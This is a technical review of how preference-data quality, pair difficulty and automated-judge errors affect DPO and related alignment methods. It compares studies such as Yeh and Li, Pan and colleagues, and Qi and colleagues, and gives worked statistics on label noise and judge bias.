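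Errors that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones. If annotators usually prefer a confident false answer to a cautious true one, the error rate e exceeds 50% for those pairs and the model learns the wrong preference. A large model may also memorize individual wrong labels, in which case the limit doesn't hold for those pairs.

Nobody knows the true error rate of the common preference datasets. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to check the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers four times and contradicted the human label for 20,938 of about 76,000 training pairs, or 27%. Some of these may be differences of opinion rather than labeling errors, because the prompt told GPT-4 to give helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight and the annotators may have weighed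 them differently.

DPO on the cleaned data raised the average reward from −10.1 to −9.4 for a Pythia model and from −9.3 to −9.0 for a LLaMA model. Starling-34B, the reward model that gave these scores, matched GPT-4's labels on 80% of the cleaned mixed test set. A model trained on GPT-4's labels would therefore tend to score higher even if the human labels were correct.

### Removing, flipping and voting

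Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods for cleaning preference data on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Some methods use GPT-4o to score both answers and flag the pair if the rejected answer scores higher. Others use reward models, and flag pairs by either the average reward gap across eight models trained on the dataset itself or the votes of six public models. The rest use rules of thumb, such as the complexity of the prompt or how much it helps a language model predict the answers. Each method that compares the two answers has one version that removes flagged pairs and another that flips their labels.

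Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B on the chosen answers of each cleaned dataset and then ran DPO on the pairs. A reward model that had taken no part in the cleaning gave these average scores:

| Cleaning | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
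| Majority of six, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six agree, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six agree, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

With GPT-4o or a majority vote, removing pairs beat flipping them on every dataset. One reason is that flipping makes correct labels wrong when they are flagged by mistake. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a method flags 250 pairs, of which 150 are wrong. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 50 wrong labels among 750, or 6.7%. Flipping them corrects 150 labels but makes 100 correct ones wrong, which leaves 150 wrong among 1,000, or 15%. By the formula above, the limit on the gap rises from 1.39 to 2.64 after removal but only to 1.73 after flipping.

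Many flagged pairs also have faults that no label could fix. Yeh and Li read 50 pairs that the majority vote had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings and a request for product descriptions without product data. Flipping a pair's labels also hurts twice in this experiment, because the model first learns to imitate the formerly rejected answer and then DPO trains it to prefer that answer.

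Yeh and Li conclude that several judges are better than one. The majority vote supports this, with the highest reward on all four datasets, but the unanimous vote doesn't. Removing only the pairs that all six models reject gave a lower reward than either no cleaning or GPT-4o's removals on three of the datasets. The majority vote would also remove all of these pairs, so it is hard to see why removing them alone would halve the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF when removing more raised it by a third. Yeh and Li report one figure per setting, with no spread over seeds, so chance may play a large part. The committee also consists of specialized reward models, whereas GPT-4o is a general chat model. Testing one committee member alone would isolate the effect of the number of judges.

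Nearly every cleaning method looks good on Yeh and Li's second score, a win-tie rate. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the model trained on uncleaned data. If the rate counts a tie as a full success, two equally good models that tie 20% of the time would each score 60%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had a win-tie rate of at least 58%, but only three raised the average reward.

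Two of the removal methods had a further advantage because Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result. For the reward-gap method on PKU-SafeRLHF, only removing 20% gave a higher average reward than no cleaning. Someone who had to choose the percentage in advance could easily have picked one that made the model worse.

### Do the chosen or the rejected answers matter more?

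Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen answers largely decides the result. Their theory describes the best solution of the DPO loss when the chosen answers come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones, independently, from π_l. The data then prefer answer a to answer b with odds of π_w(a)π_l(b) to π_w(b)π_l(a). As with label noise, the best implicit gap is the logarithm of the odds, which leads to

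$$\pi_{DPO}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)$$

The formula alone doesn't give the chosen answers more weight than the rejected ones, since π_w and π_l enter as a plain ratio. Pan and colleagues argue that changes to π_l matter little where π_w is small. The table shows how often the trained model would give the good answer when β = 1 and the reference model gives equal probability to three answers, one good, one mediocre and one bad.

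| Chosen answers (good / mediocre / bad) | Rejected answers (good / mediocre / bad) | Good answer after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 20% / 40% / 40% | 89% |
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 20% / 20% / 60% | 83% |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 20% / 40% / 40% | 67% |
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 50% / 25% / 25% | 67% |

Replacing mediocre rejected answers with bad ones has little effect on alignment results. But including more good answers among the rejected ones harms results as much as using worse preferred answers.

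To test the theory, Pan and colleagues gave each prompt five answers, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. They kept one side of the pair fixed, varied the other, and averaged over three seeds. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 12.7% before DPO:

| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best / high | 33.6% | 19.6% |
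| Best / medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best / low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best / worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| High / worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium / worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low / worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, varying the rejected answer moved the win rate by 3 points, and varying the chosen answer moved it by 11. Varying the chosen answer also changes the reward gap between the two answers, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. With identical chosen answers, widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8. With the gap nearly constant, better chosen answers added 7 to 9 points. The pattern is weaker on other benchmarks. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed between 78.6% and 80.8% for all the UltraFeedback pairings.

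Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, where they call the choice of the rejected answer crucial. They had each model write 200 answers per prompt and scored them with a reward model. They picked answers at seven points of the score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They trained 21 versions of each of four models, one for each possible pairing of these points.

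The best pairing in most cases was a chosen answer at μ + 2σ and a rejected one at μ − 2σ. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than the usual pairing of the maximum with the minimum. With the rejected answer at μ + σ, close to the chosen one, the win rate was 34.6%. Pairs that used the minimum as the rejected answer produced the lowest training loss but not the best results, and Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting.

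Much of the conflict comes from the different ranges of answers the two groups tested. The lowest of 200 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of five lies only 1.2 below. Pan and colleagues had five answers per prompt, so they never tested rejected answers as extreme as the lowest of 200. Xiao and colleagues' practical recipe rejects the lowest of five random samples, which is close to the "worst" answer that did best for Pan and colleagues. Both groups also found that raising the quality of the chosen answers helps.

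The two studies' results still differ for rejected answers that are nearly as good as the chosen ones. Using these lowered Xiao and colleagues' results by 14 points but Pan and colleagues' by only 3. The source of the answers may explain this. Xiao and colleagues' models learned from their own answers, while Pan and colleagues used answers from various other models, which in UltraFeedback include some by GPT-4. A model can improve just by imitating these answers. When Pan and colleagues trained their model on only the best UltraFeedback answers, with no rejected answers, it reached 35.8%, against 36.5% for DPO with the best and worst answers. A model presumably learns less from imitating its own above-average answers, so its improvement depends more on the contrast with the rejected ones. Neither group tested this explanation by varying both the source of the answers and the choice of rejected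 answer in the same experiment.

### Comparing whole datasets

Real datasets differ in all these respects at once, and "chosen" means something different in each. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored the answers. In HelpSteer2, people rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Djuhera and colleagues averaged those ratings to make pairs, so a wordier answer can be chosen over a more helpful one. In Code-Preference-Pairs, the rejected answer is a working program with bugs added deliberately. ORPO and TuluDPO combine earlier datasets, and TuluDPO includes UltraFeedback.

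Djuhera and colleagues had a language model rate every prompt and a reward model score every answer. In all the datasets except the code pairs, the reward model scored the rejected answer above the chosen one in 20–30% of cases. The reward model was trained partly on UltraFeedback, so it isn't a fully independent check on UltraFeedback or on the mixtures that contain it. Prompts with higher ratings generally had chosen answers with higher scores.

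The group then built its own mixture, UltraMix, in three steps:

1. It kept pairs with a good or excellent prompt, a task that was not very easy, and a higher reward for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. It also dropped duplicates and pairs whose chosen answer had a low reward, which left 170,000 pairs.
2. The resulting models were weak at code and at following instructions, so it added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code.
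3. It added 3,000 pairs on information seeking and reasoning, with slightly lower demands on the prompt.

The table gives averages over the 14 benchmarks, with the same training settings throughout:

| Training data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 11,000 | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | about 60,000 | 51.4 | 58.4 |
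| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first step | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, final | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

UltraMix beat TuluDPO with 30% fewer pairs and also came first on six further models, so its advantage doesn't depend on one model. It may depend on the benchmarks, though, because Djuhera and colleagues chose the additions after seeing where the first version fell short, then measured the improvement on the same 14 tests. About nine tenths of UltraMix's lead over TuluDPO on the Llama model appeared after those additions. UltraFeedback also takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, the test where UltraMix gained most on the Llama model, but leaving that test out would reduce the lead only from 2.1 points to 1.7.

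A smaller experiment on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, tested the effect of contradictory labels by removing only the pairs in which the reward model preferred the rejected answer. This raised the average score by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Most of UltraMix's larger gain over TuluDPO probably comes from the choice of tasks and prompts.

### When a method gets credit for its data

Researchers who propose an alignment method often prepare their own training data too. If they then compare their result with a published DPO score, the difference includes the effect of the data. Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B with several methods on both versions of PKU-SafeRLHF, and their results show how large that effect can be. IPO and SLiC are alternatives to DPO that use different losses. The figures are average rewards.

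| Method | Original data | After removal by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.32 | 8.48 |
| SLiC | 5.70 | 6.88 |
| IPO | 4.81 | 7.21 |

A paper that ran IPO on the cleaned data and quoted DPO's score on the original data would report a lead of 0.89 for IPO. On the same data, DPO leads by 1.51 before cleaning and 1.27 after it. The false lead is the sum of a real deficit and a larger gain from the data:

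$$7.21-6.32=(7.21-8.48)+(8.48-6.32)=-1.27+2.16$$

Running both methods on the cleaned data would have revealed the mistake. But even a fair comparison on one dataset may not hold on another, since IPO also ranked below SLiC before the cleaning and above it afterward.

Better scores can also be wrongly credited to better data when the same model selects the training pairs and scores the result. Suppose a reward model overrates answers with many headings. Selecting pairs by its scores teaches the trained model to write more headings, and the reward model then gives those answers higher scores. Yeh and Li came close to this by using GPT-4o with the same prompt to clean the data and to judge the win-tie rate. Any advantage was too small to put GPT-4o's method ahead on three of the four datasets, where the data it had cleaned by removal led to a lower win-tie rate than the majority vote's.

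Liu and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with rewards from Starling-7B and other reward models, then scored them with the related Starling-34B. As a separate check, human annotators compared the models' answers with the dataset's chosen answers. The model trained with Starling-7B lost 2% of these comparisons, while the one trained with Beaver-7B, which also had the lowest Starling-34B score, lost 25%. Pan and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues selected pairs with a reward model and scored the results with a different model, AlpacaEval's judge, although two different models can still give high scores to the same kind of answer.

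## Do easy or hard preference pairs train better models?

A preference pair is easy when the chosen answer is clearly better than the rejected one, and hard when the two are close. Researchers usually measure difficulty by the reward gap, and a small gap means a hard pair. Anyone who can train on only part of a dataset has to decide which kind to keep, and the published advice conflicts.

There are plausible arguments for both hard and easy pairs. DPO updates shrink as the model's implicit reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows, so a model soon learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly. But the preference in a hard pair may depend on a difference that a small model can't detect, and the label is more likely to be wrong.

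### Three studies and their advice

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend hard pairs. They compute the implicit reward gap of a preference-aligned Llama 3 model for every pair, then train a different model on the tenth of the pairs with the smallest gaps.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recommend leaving hard pairs out, because they think such pairs exceed the model's capacity. Their method, Selective DPO, has three steps:

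1. Split the dataset into random halves and run DPO on each half. Three different splits give six scoring models.
2. Compute each pair's DPO loss under the three models that did not train on it, and take the average.
3. Run DPO on the pairs with the lowest average loss, from easy to hard.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep the hard pairs but train on them differently. They count a pair as harder when the dataset's ratings of its two answers are closer. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5. On the remaining pairs it uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen answer and ignores the rejected one.

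The win rates in this table are length-controlled ones on AlpacaEval 2.

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Models trained | Data | Judge | Main numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit reward gap in a separate aligned model | Tulu 3 8B; Gemma 2 2B as a reward model | SHP, Skywork, UltraFeedback, RLHFlow | GPT-4o | Hardest 10%: 17.9–20.6%; random 10%: 16.6–19.6%; all pairs: 17.8–18.7% |
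| Gao and colleagues | DPO loss under models trained on the other half | Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B | UltraFeedback, Argilla-7k | GPT-4 Turbo; ArmoRM, a reward model | Easiest 50%: 27.1% (Mistral), 24.9% (Llama); all pairs: 15.1%, 18.2% |
| Pang and colleagues | Difference between the dataset's ratings | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B | UltraFeedback, Argilla-7k | GPT-4.1 | MixDPO: 14.4% (Llama), 7.7% (Mistral); DPO on all pairs: 9.4%, 5.1% |

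Win rates from different rows aren't comparable. Gao and colleagues copied their DPO scores from an earlier paper, while Pang and colleagues ran their own tests on the models released with that paper. As a result, what appears to be the same Llama model scores 18.2% in one row and 9.4% in the other.

In all four of Qi and colleagues' comparisons, training on the hardest tenth of pairs gave a higher win rate than training on a random tenth, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. A win rate near 18% on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so any one of these leads could be chance. The leads were larger for reward models, at 1.3 to 4.0 points on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. Qi and colleagues also write that their selection beat the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases on this test, but their printed results show that it did so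 in 11 of 20. On Skywork's data, accuracy on the reasoning questions was 61% with the hardest tenth and 84% with all pairs.

Gao and colleagues report larger gains, but these also need some correction. Their headline gain of 9 to 16 points in raw win rate compares their own tuned runs with the copied DPO scores. In a more controlled experiment, with the same training recipe, four models and three seeds, including the hard pairs lowered the win rate on UltraFeedback by 9.4%. Longer answers explain part of the gain. For Mistral, Selective DPO led DPO by 16.4 points in raw win rate and by 12.0 after correcting for length. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours long answers. When Pang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, its raw win rate was 30.4%, compared with 16.8% for DPO, but after the length correction it was 8.9%, compared with 9.4% for DPO.

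### Nearly the same measure, opposite advice

The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(t), so it falls as the implicit gap t rises. A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a gap of 0 gives 0.69, and a gap of −2 gives 2.13. When the same model scores every pair, ranking pairs from highest to lowest loss is therefore the same as ranking them from smallest to largest gap. If Qi and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used the same scoring model, one group would train on the same pairs that the other discards first.

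The formula therefore can't explain the conflict, but the choice of scoring model might. Gao and colleagues score pairs with copies of the model they plan to train, after training each copy on half of the dataset. A high loss means that the model still ranks the pair wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin. Which pairs are hard may depend on the model. When Gao and colleagues trained a 7B model, using a 3B model's ranking of the pairs gave slightly worse results than using the 7B model's own ranking. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* also argues that data selection has to adapt to the model. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, use an outside model and report that their method works with several such models.

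The two groups also kept different amounts of data. Qi and colleagues found that keeping 10–15% worked best, while Gao and colleagues kept half or more and found that a very small share of the easiest pairs did worse. Qi and colleagues included Selective DPO in their comparison but limited it to 10% of the pairs. At that share, it beat random selection for reward models on all four datasets, but not in length-controlled win rate after DPO on any of them. They also describe it as using "policy margin and reward-model uncertainty", which is not Gao and colleagues' criterion, so they may have tested a different method.

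Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, which is negative when the scoring model gives the rejected answer a higher score. If at least 10% of pairs have negative gaps, the hardest tenth consists entirely of such pairs. That is likely, since Djuhera and colleagues' reward model scored the rejected answer higher in well over 10% of pairs in most of the datasets they examined. Qi and colleagues' theoretical argument doesn't explain why training on pairs with negative gaps should help. It covers only gaps of zero or more, where the DPO weight is largest for the smallest gap. It also concerns the gap in the model being trained, where every pair starts with a gap of zero and therefore the same weight, regardless of its gap in the scoring model.

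### Too hard, or wrongly labelled?

Gao and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that hard pairs are difficult rather than wrongly labelled. In 40 runs with four models and different random samples of the training data, they recorded the training step after which the model reliably ranked each of 300 test pairs correctly. The models learned the pairs in a very similar order across runs. But a wrongly labelled pair would also be learned late in every run, because it contradicts what the model learns from the other pairs, so the order can be reliable without being a valid measure of difficulty.

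They also flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, but performance still dropped. This rules out that most of those labels were wrong, but many could still have been. For example, if 45% were wrong before the flip, 55% would be wrong after it.

The best evidence that a model's capacity limits which pairs it can use comes from Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. The 3B model performed best after training on the easiest 64% of the pairs, and the 14B model after training on the easiest 81%. Larger models can apparently use harder pairs, although they might just tolerate wrong labels better.

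Pairs with a small measured gap contain more wrong labels even when the scoring errors are purely random. Suppose that the chosen answer should be the better one, the true gap is 0.5, and the measured gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the dataset's makers label the answer with the higher measured score as chosen, the chance of a reversed label is

$$P(0.5+\varepsilon<0)=\Phi(-0.5)\approx 0.31$$

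where ε is the error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a true gap of 1 the chance is 16%, and with a true gap of 2 it is about 2%.

Selecting pairs by the same noisy scores makes the problem worse. If every pair in a dataset has a true gap of 0.5, all pairs are equally difficult. Yet 44% of pairs with a measured difference below 0.5 in either direction would have reversed labels, compared with one in eight of those with a difference above 1.5. A researcher who trained one model on each group would probably find that the "easy" pairs work better, although the groups differ only in label errors.

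Some advocates of large gaps make this argument about noise. *Less is More* (2025) selects pairs with large gaps to counter noisy data, and combines the gap from an outside reward model with the implicit reward gap because both contain errors. In the example above, averaging two scores with independent errors would lower the chance of a reversed label from 31% to 24%. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, derive a related result from the Bradley-Terry model. When gaps are large and consistent, the loss on a finite sample is closer to its expected value. The reward models they trained on such pairs were also more accurate.

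### Hard pairs with a different loss

Pang and colleagues first confirmed that hard pairs make poor DPO data. They drew 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels of UltraFeedback and ran DPO on each group. The win rate fell as the rating differences shrank. They suspect the cause is likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both answers. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. When the answers are nearly identical, lowering the probability of the rejected one can easily lower that of the chosen one too.

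Imitation avoids the problem because it only raises the probability of the chosen answer. It is also less sensitive to wrong labels. If two answers are almost equally good, a reversed label reverses the DPO step, but imitating the slightly worse answer does little harm.

The results support a limited use of this idea. On Llama 3, MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% when it used imitation for pairs with a rating difference below 0.5, about a tenth of the data. Raising the threshold to 1 lowered the win rate to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 lowered it to 3.8%, about the same as before alignment. Either DPO needs the moderately hard pairs or too much imitation harms the model. The 0.5 threshold also scored best on the benchmark used for the main comparison, which biases that comparison in MixDPO's favor. On Arena-Hard, where it had no such advantage, MixDPO scored 16.6% on Llama 3,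 compared with 20.4% for ordinary DPO.

MixDPO's lead over Selective DPO is less informative. On an instruction-tuned Llama 3, Pang and colleagues measured 3.3% for Selective DPO and 19.5% for ordinary DPO, a gap so large that it looks more like a failed run than an effect of leaving out hard pairs.

### When the true gap is known

At the ICLR 2026 conference, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, presented a study designed to separate difficulty from the factors that usually accompany it. They assume access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth, and define difficulty as the reward gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. They then compare easy and hard pairs in three kinds of training:

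- fitting a reward model,
- DPO,
- group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Easier pairs consistently led to better performance than harder ones, and the advantage was largest for small base models. It persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on only the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the post-training compute.

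With an oracle, a small gap means that the answers really are close, and the label can always be correct, so wrong labels can't explain the advantage of easy pairs. The larger effect in small models also fits Gao and colleagues' explanation that some pairs exceed a model's capacity. The finding is much harder to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' advice, unless the pairs they selected have some useful property other than a small true gap.

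Real data have no ground-truth scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people who agree that the gap between two answers is 0.5 would still pick the lower-scoring one 38% of the time, and in practice they may not agree on the gap. Real scoring errors also follow patterns, such as a reward model's bias toward long answers. Selecting pairs by their measured gap passes that bias on to the trained model, which random noise around an oracle's scores would not do.

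An oracle also doesn't separate the size of the gap from the quality of the chosen answer. Pairs with a large gap tend to have better chosen answers, and in Pan and colleagues' experiments, better chosen answers helped much more than a wider gap did. To show that the gap itself matters, researchers would have to compare easy and hard pairs with equally good chosen answers. Finding the easiest 20% of a real dataset also requires scoring all of it first, which reduces the saving.

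The results of *Hard Examples Are All You Need* seem to contradict the result for GRPO because the study measures the difficulty of prompts rather than pairs. It samples several answers to each prompt from the base model to measure difficulty, and reports gains of up to 47% from training on the hardest examples and the smallest gains from the easiest. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be right in 66% of cases, so they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A pair with a large reward gap doesn't have this problem, since its two answers differ in quality by definition.

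Hard prompts aren't always better, though. *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a model on preferences between its own answers and measures a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of the model's answers to it. The hardest quarter of the prompts gave worse results than an equal number of easier ones, and adding it to the easier ones didn't help.

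### Is selection better than chance?

A selected subset should at least beat a random subset of the same size. When Qi and colleagues trained on Skywork, a random 10% of the pairs gave a win rate of 19.6%, compared with 18.1% for the full dataset and 20.6% for the hardest 10%. Most of the improvement over the full dataset came without selecting pairs by difficulty. Gao and colleagues' benchmark results include no model trained on a random half of the data. Their checkpoints offer a rough substitute, since a run in random order has used a random half by its midpoint.

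*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares random selection with active preference learning in online DPO, where the model keeps generating new answers during training and a judge labels pairs of them. Active preference learning first picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain. From the answers to those prompts, it then picks the easy pairs, meaning those with the largest implicit reward gap.

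The experiments covered four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, from a small reward model to the GPT-5 family. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random sampling, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well.

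Active selection did help with stability in one fragile case, Gemma 2B trained on harmlessness data with the Beaver reward model as judge. Average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks changed by −9.6 points with random selection (standard deviation 15.9) and +0.1 with active selection (standard deviation 0.4), so some of the random runs had collapsed and others had not. The study tested only one selection method and two sources of data, and it didn't compare hard pairs directly with easy ones. The results do suggest that it takes several seeds to establish a lead of about a point over random selection.

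### Would the same examples count as hard a second time?

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) examines how consistently difficulty labels repeat across measurements in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is right. Researchers often call a prompt hard if the model solves it in at most 10% of its attempts, and they estimate that rate from a few sampled answers. With eight samples, a prompt counts as hard only if all eight answers are wrong. A prompt that the model solves 5% of the time is labeled hard in 66% of measurements, and one that it solves 20% of the time is still labeled hard in 17%.

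Chakma and colleagues used a small Qwen model and 1,023 mathematics problems. They compared two sets of hard prompts by their Jaccard similarity, the number of prompts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. They calculated how it depends on the number of samples:

| Samples per prompt | Expected similarity of two measurements |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.80 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
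| 2,111 | 0.95 |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because their data had 128 samples per prompt. To test the calculation, they predicted the similarities for 40 and 64 samples before measuring them. The measured similarities were 0.85 and 0.87, slightly above the predicted 0.81 and 0.84 but within the stated intervals. The numbers apply only to this model and these problems, because they depend on how many prompts lie near the 10% limit.

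The rule for combining several runs mattered even more. An earlier study had described some hard prompts as "unlearnable", leaving out those that never earned a reward. Chakma and colleagues started from 292 hard prompts and five training runs. They were left with 74 prompts when they removed every prompt that earned no reward in at least one run, and 228 when they removed only those that earned no reward in any of the five. Performance on the supposedly unlearnable prompts improved during training, at about a third of the rate of the learnable ones.

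Unstable labels don't necessarily harm training. Chakma and colleagues trained models with two versions of the selection rule, which removed about 5% and about 28% of the usable training signal. The resulting models differed by less than one point in accuracy, although the experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size. Claiming that particular examples are too hard to learn requires much more stable labels than filtering out roughly the right ones.

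Gao and colleagues ran the same check on preference pairs by ranking a dataset with different scoring models, and found that the hardest halves were consistently very similar. But two random halves already have a similarity of about 0.33, compared with 0.05 for two random tenths, so this result is weak evidence about whether a hardest tenth like Qi and colleagues' would contain the same pairs if a different model ranked the dataset.

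## How do errors of an automated judge distort a comparison of methods?

Most of the alignment results described so far depend on an automated judge, and a lead of one or two points means little if the judge's errors are larger than that. Some errors shrink the gap between two methods without changing which one leads, while others make the worse method appear better.

### Equal and unequal errors

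Suppose a judge marks each of a model's answers as harmful or harmless. Let p be the true share of harmful answers. The judge's sensitivity s is the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful, and its specificity c is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmless. The rate it reports is

$$r = ps + (1-p)(1-c)$$

The first term counts the harmful answers that the judge correctly flags, and the second counts the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Suppose 5% of model A's answers and 10% of model B's are harmful. With s = 0.90 and c = 0.95, the measured rates are 9.25% for A and 13.5% for B. Both are too high, because harmless answers are so common that the judge wrongly flags more of them than it misses harmful ones, but A still looks safer. When the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by s + c − 1. Here that factor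 is 0.85, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.25. If the judge were right only 70% of the time on either kind of answer, the gap would be 2 points, and a test of ordinary size could easily fail to detect it.

Grading more answers doesn't correct the judge's errors, and only measures the wrong rate more precisely. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a judge with s = 0.90 and c = 0.70 on 1,000 answers. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate.

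Errors distort a comparison more when the judge's error rates differ between the models. Suppose A explains at length why it won't help, and the judge mistakes some of these explanations for harmful advice, while B's short refusals are easy to recognise. With s = 0.90 for both models but c = 0.90 for A and 0.99 for B, the judge reports 14.0% for A and 9.9% for B. A looks worse, although it gives half as many harmful answers as B. A smaller difference in c can also reverse the order. If c is 0.95 for B, this happens once c for A falls below about 0.905.

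### What a correction costs

Solving the formula for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests:

$$\hat p = \frac{r + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

With s = 0.90 and c = 0.95, a reported rate of 9.25% is corrected to 0.0425/0.85, or 5%. In practice s and c are unknown, so Lee and colleagues estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. They also calculate how much the uncertainty of those estimates adds to the uncertainty of the score.

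Correcting for the judge's errors can add a lot of uncertainty. Suppose people label 200 randomly drawn answers from model A and find 10 harmful, and the judge grades another 1,000. By the large-sample formula, the corrected rate of 5% has a margin of ±4.2 points, compared with ±3.0 points for the 200 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and unlimited answers to grade, the correction can be more precise than human labels alone only if both values exceed about 0.85. At 0.90, it is more precise only for true rates between 17% and 83%.

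The method was tested on win rates from Chatbot Arena, with visitors' votes treated as the truth. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the raw win rates of all six tested models were biased. The correction brought the bias close to zero, but the confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. The results were similar with newer judges such as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and raw verdicts sometimes ranked the models in the wrong order. On Chatbot Arena, none of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than human labels alone, whereas on AlpacaEval even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

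A common shortcut is to calibrate the judge once and apply the result to every model. This can't correct a false ranking, because applying the same increasing function to both scores never changes their order. In the example where A looked worse, pooling the two models gives c of about 0.945, and the "corrected" rates are 10.1% for A and 5.2% for B, almost exactly the reverse of the true rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers justify shared calibration and report how much the judge's accuracy differs between the compared models. It also warns that in a near-tie, even a modest leftover bias can produce a false winner. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead estimates the score and the judge's error rates together, and lets those rates differ between groups of answers.

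### Answer order and length

In alignment, the first cause of unequal errors that researchers usually control for is the order of the answers. A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. Suppose the judge decides on merit in 80% of comparisons and picks the first answer in the rest. A method that is as good as the reference, and whose answers always come first, then has a win rate of 60%. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts brings this back to 50%. If all methods face the same reference from the same position, they get a similar advantage, so order matters most when researchers compare win rates from tests that ordered the answers differently.

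In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) had each judge compare 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions in both orders, which doubled the work to 24,498 verdicts per judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* still lists answer order as a source of systematic error in judges, but it relies on earlier studies, which provide little evidence of how strong this bias is in the newest judges.

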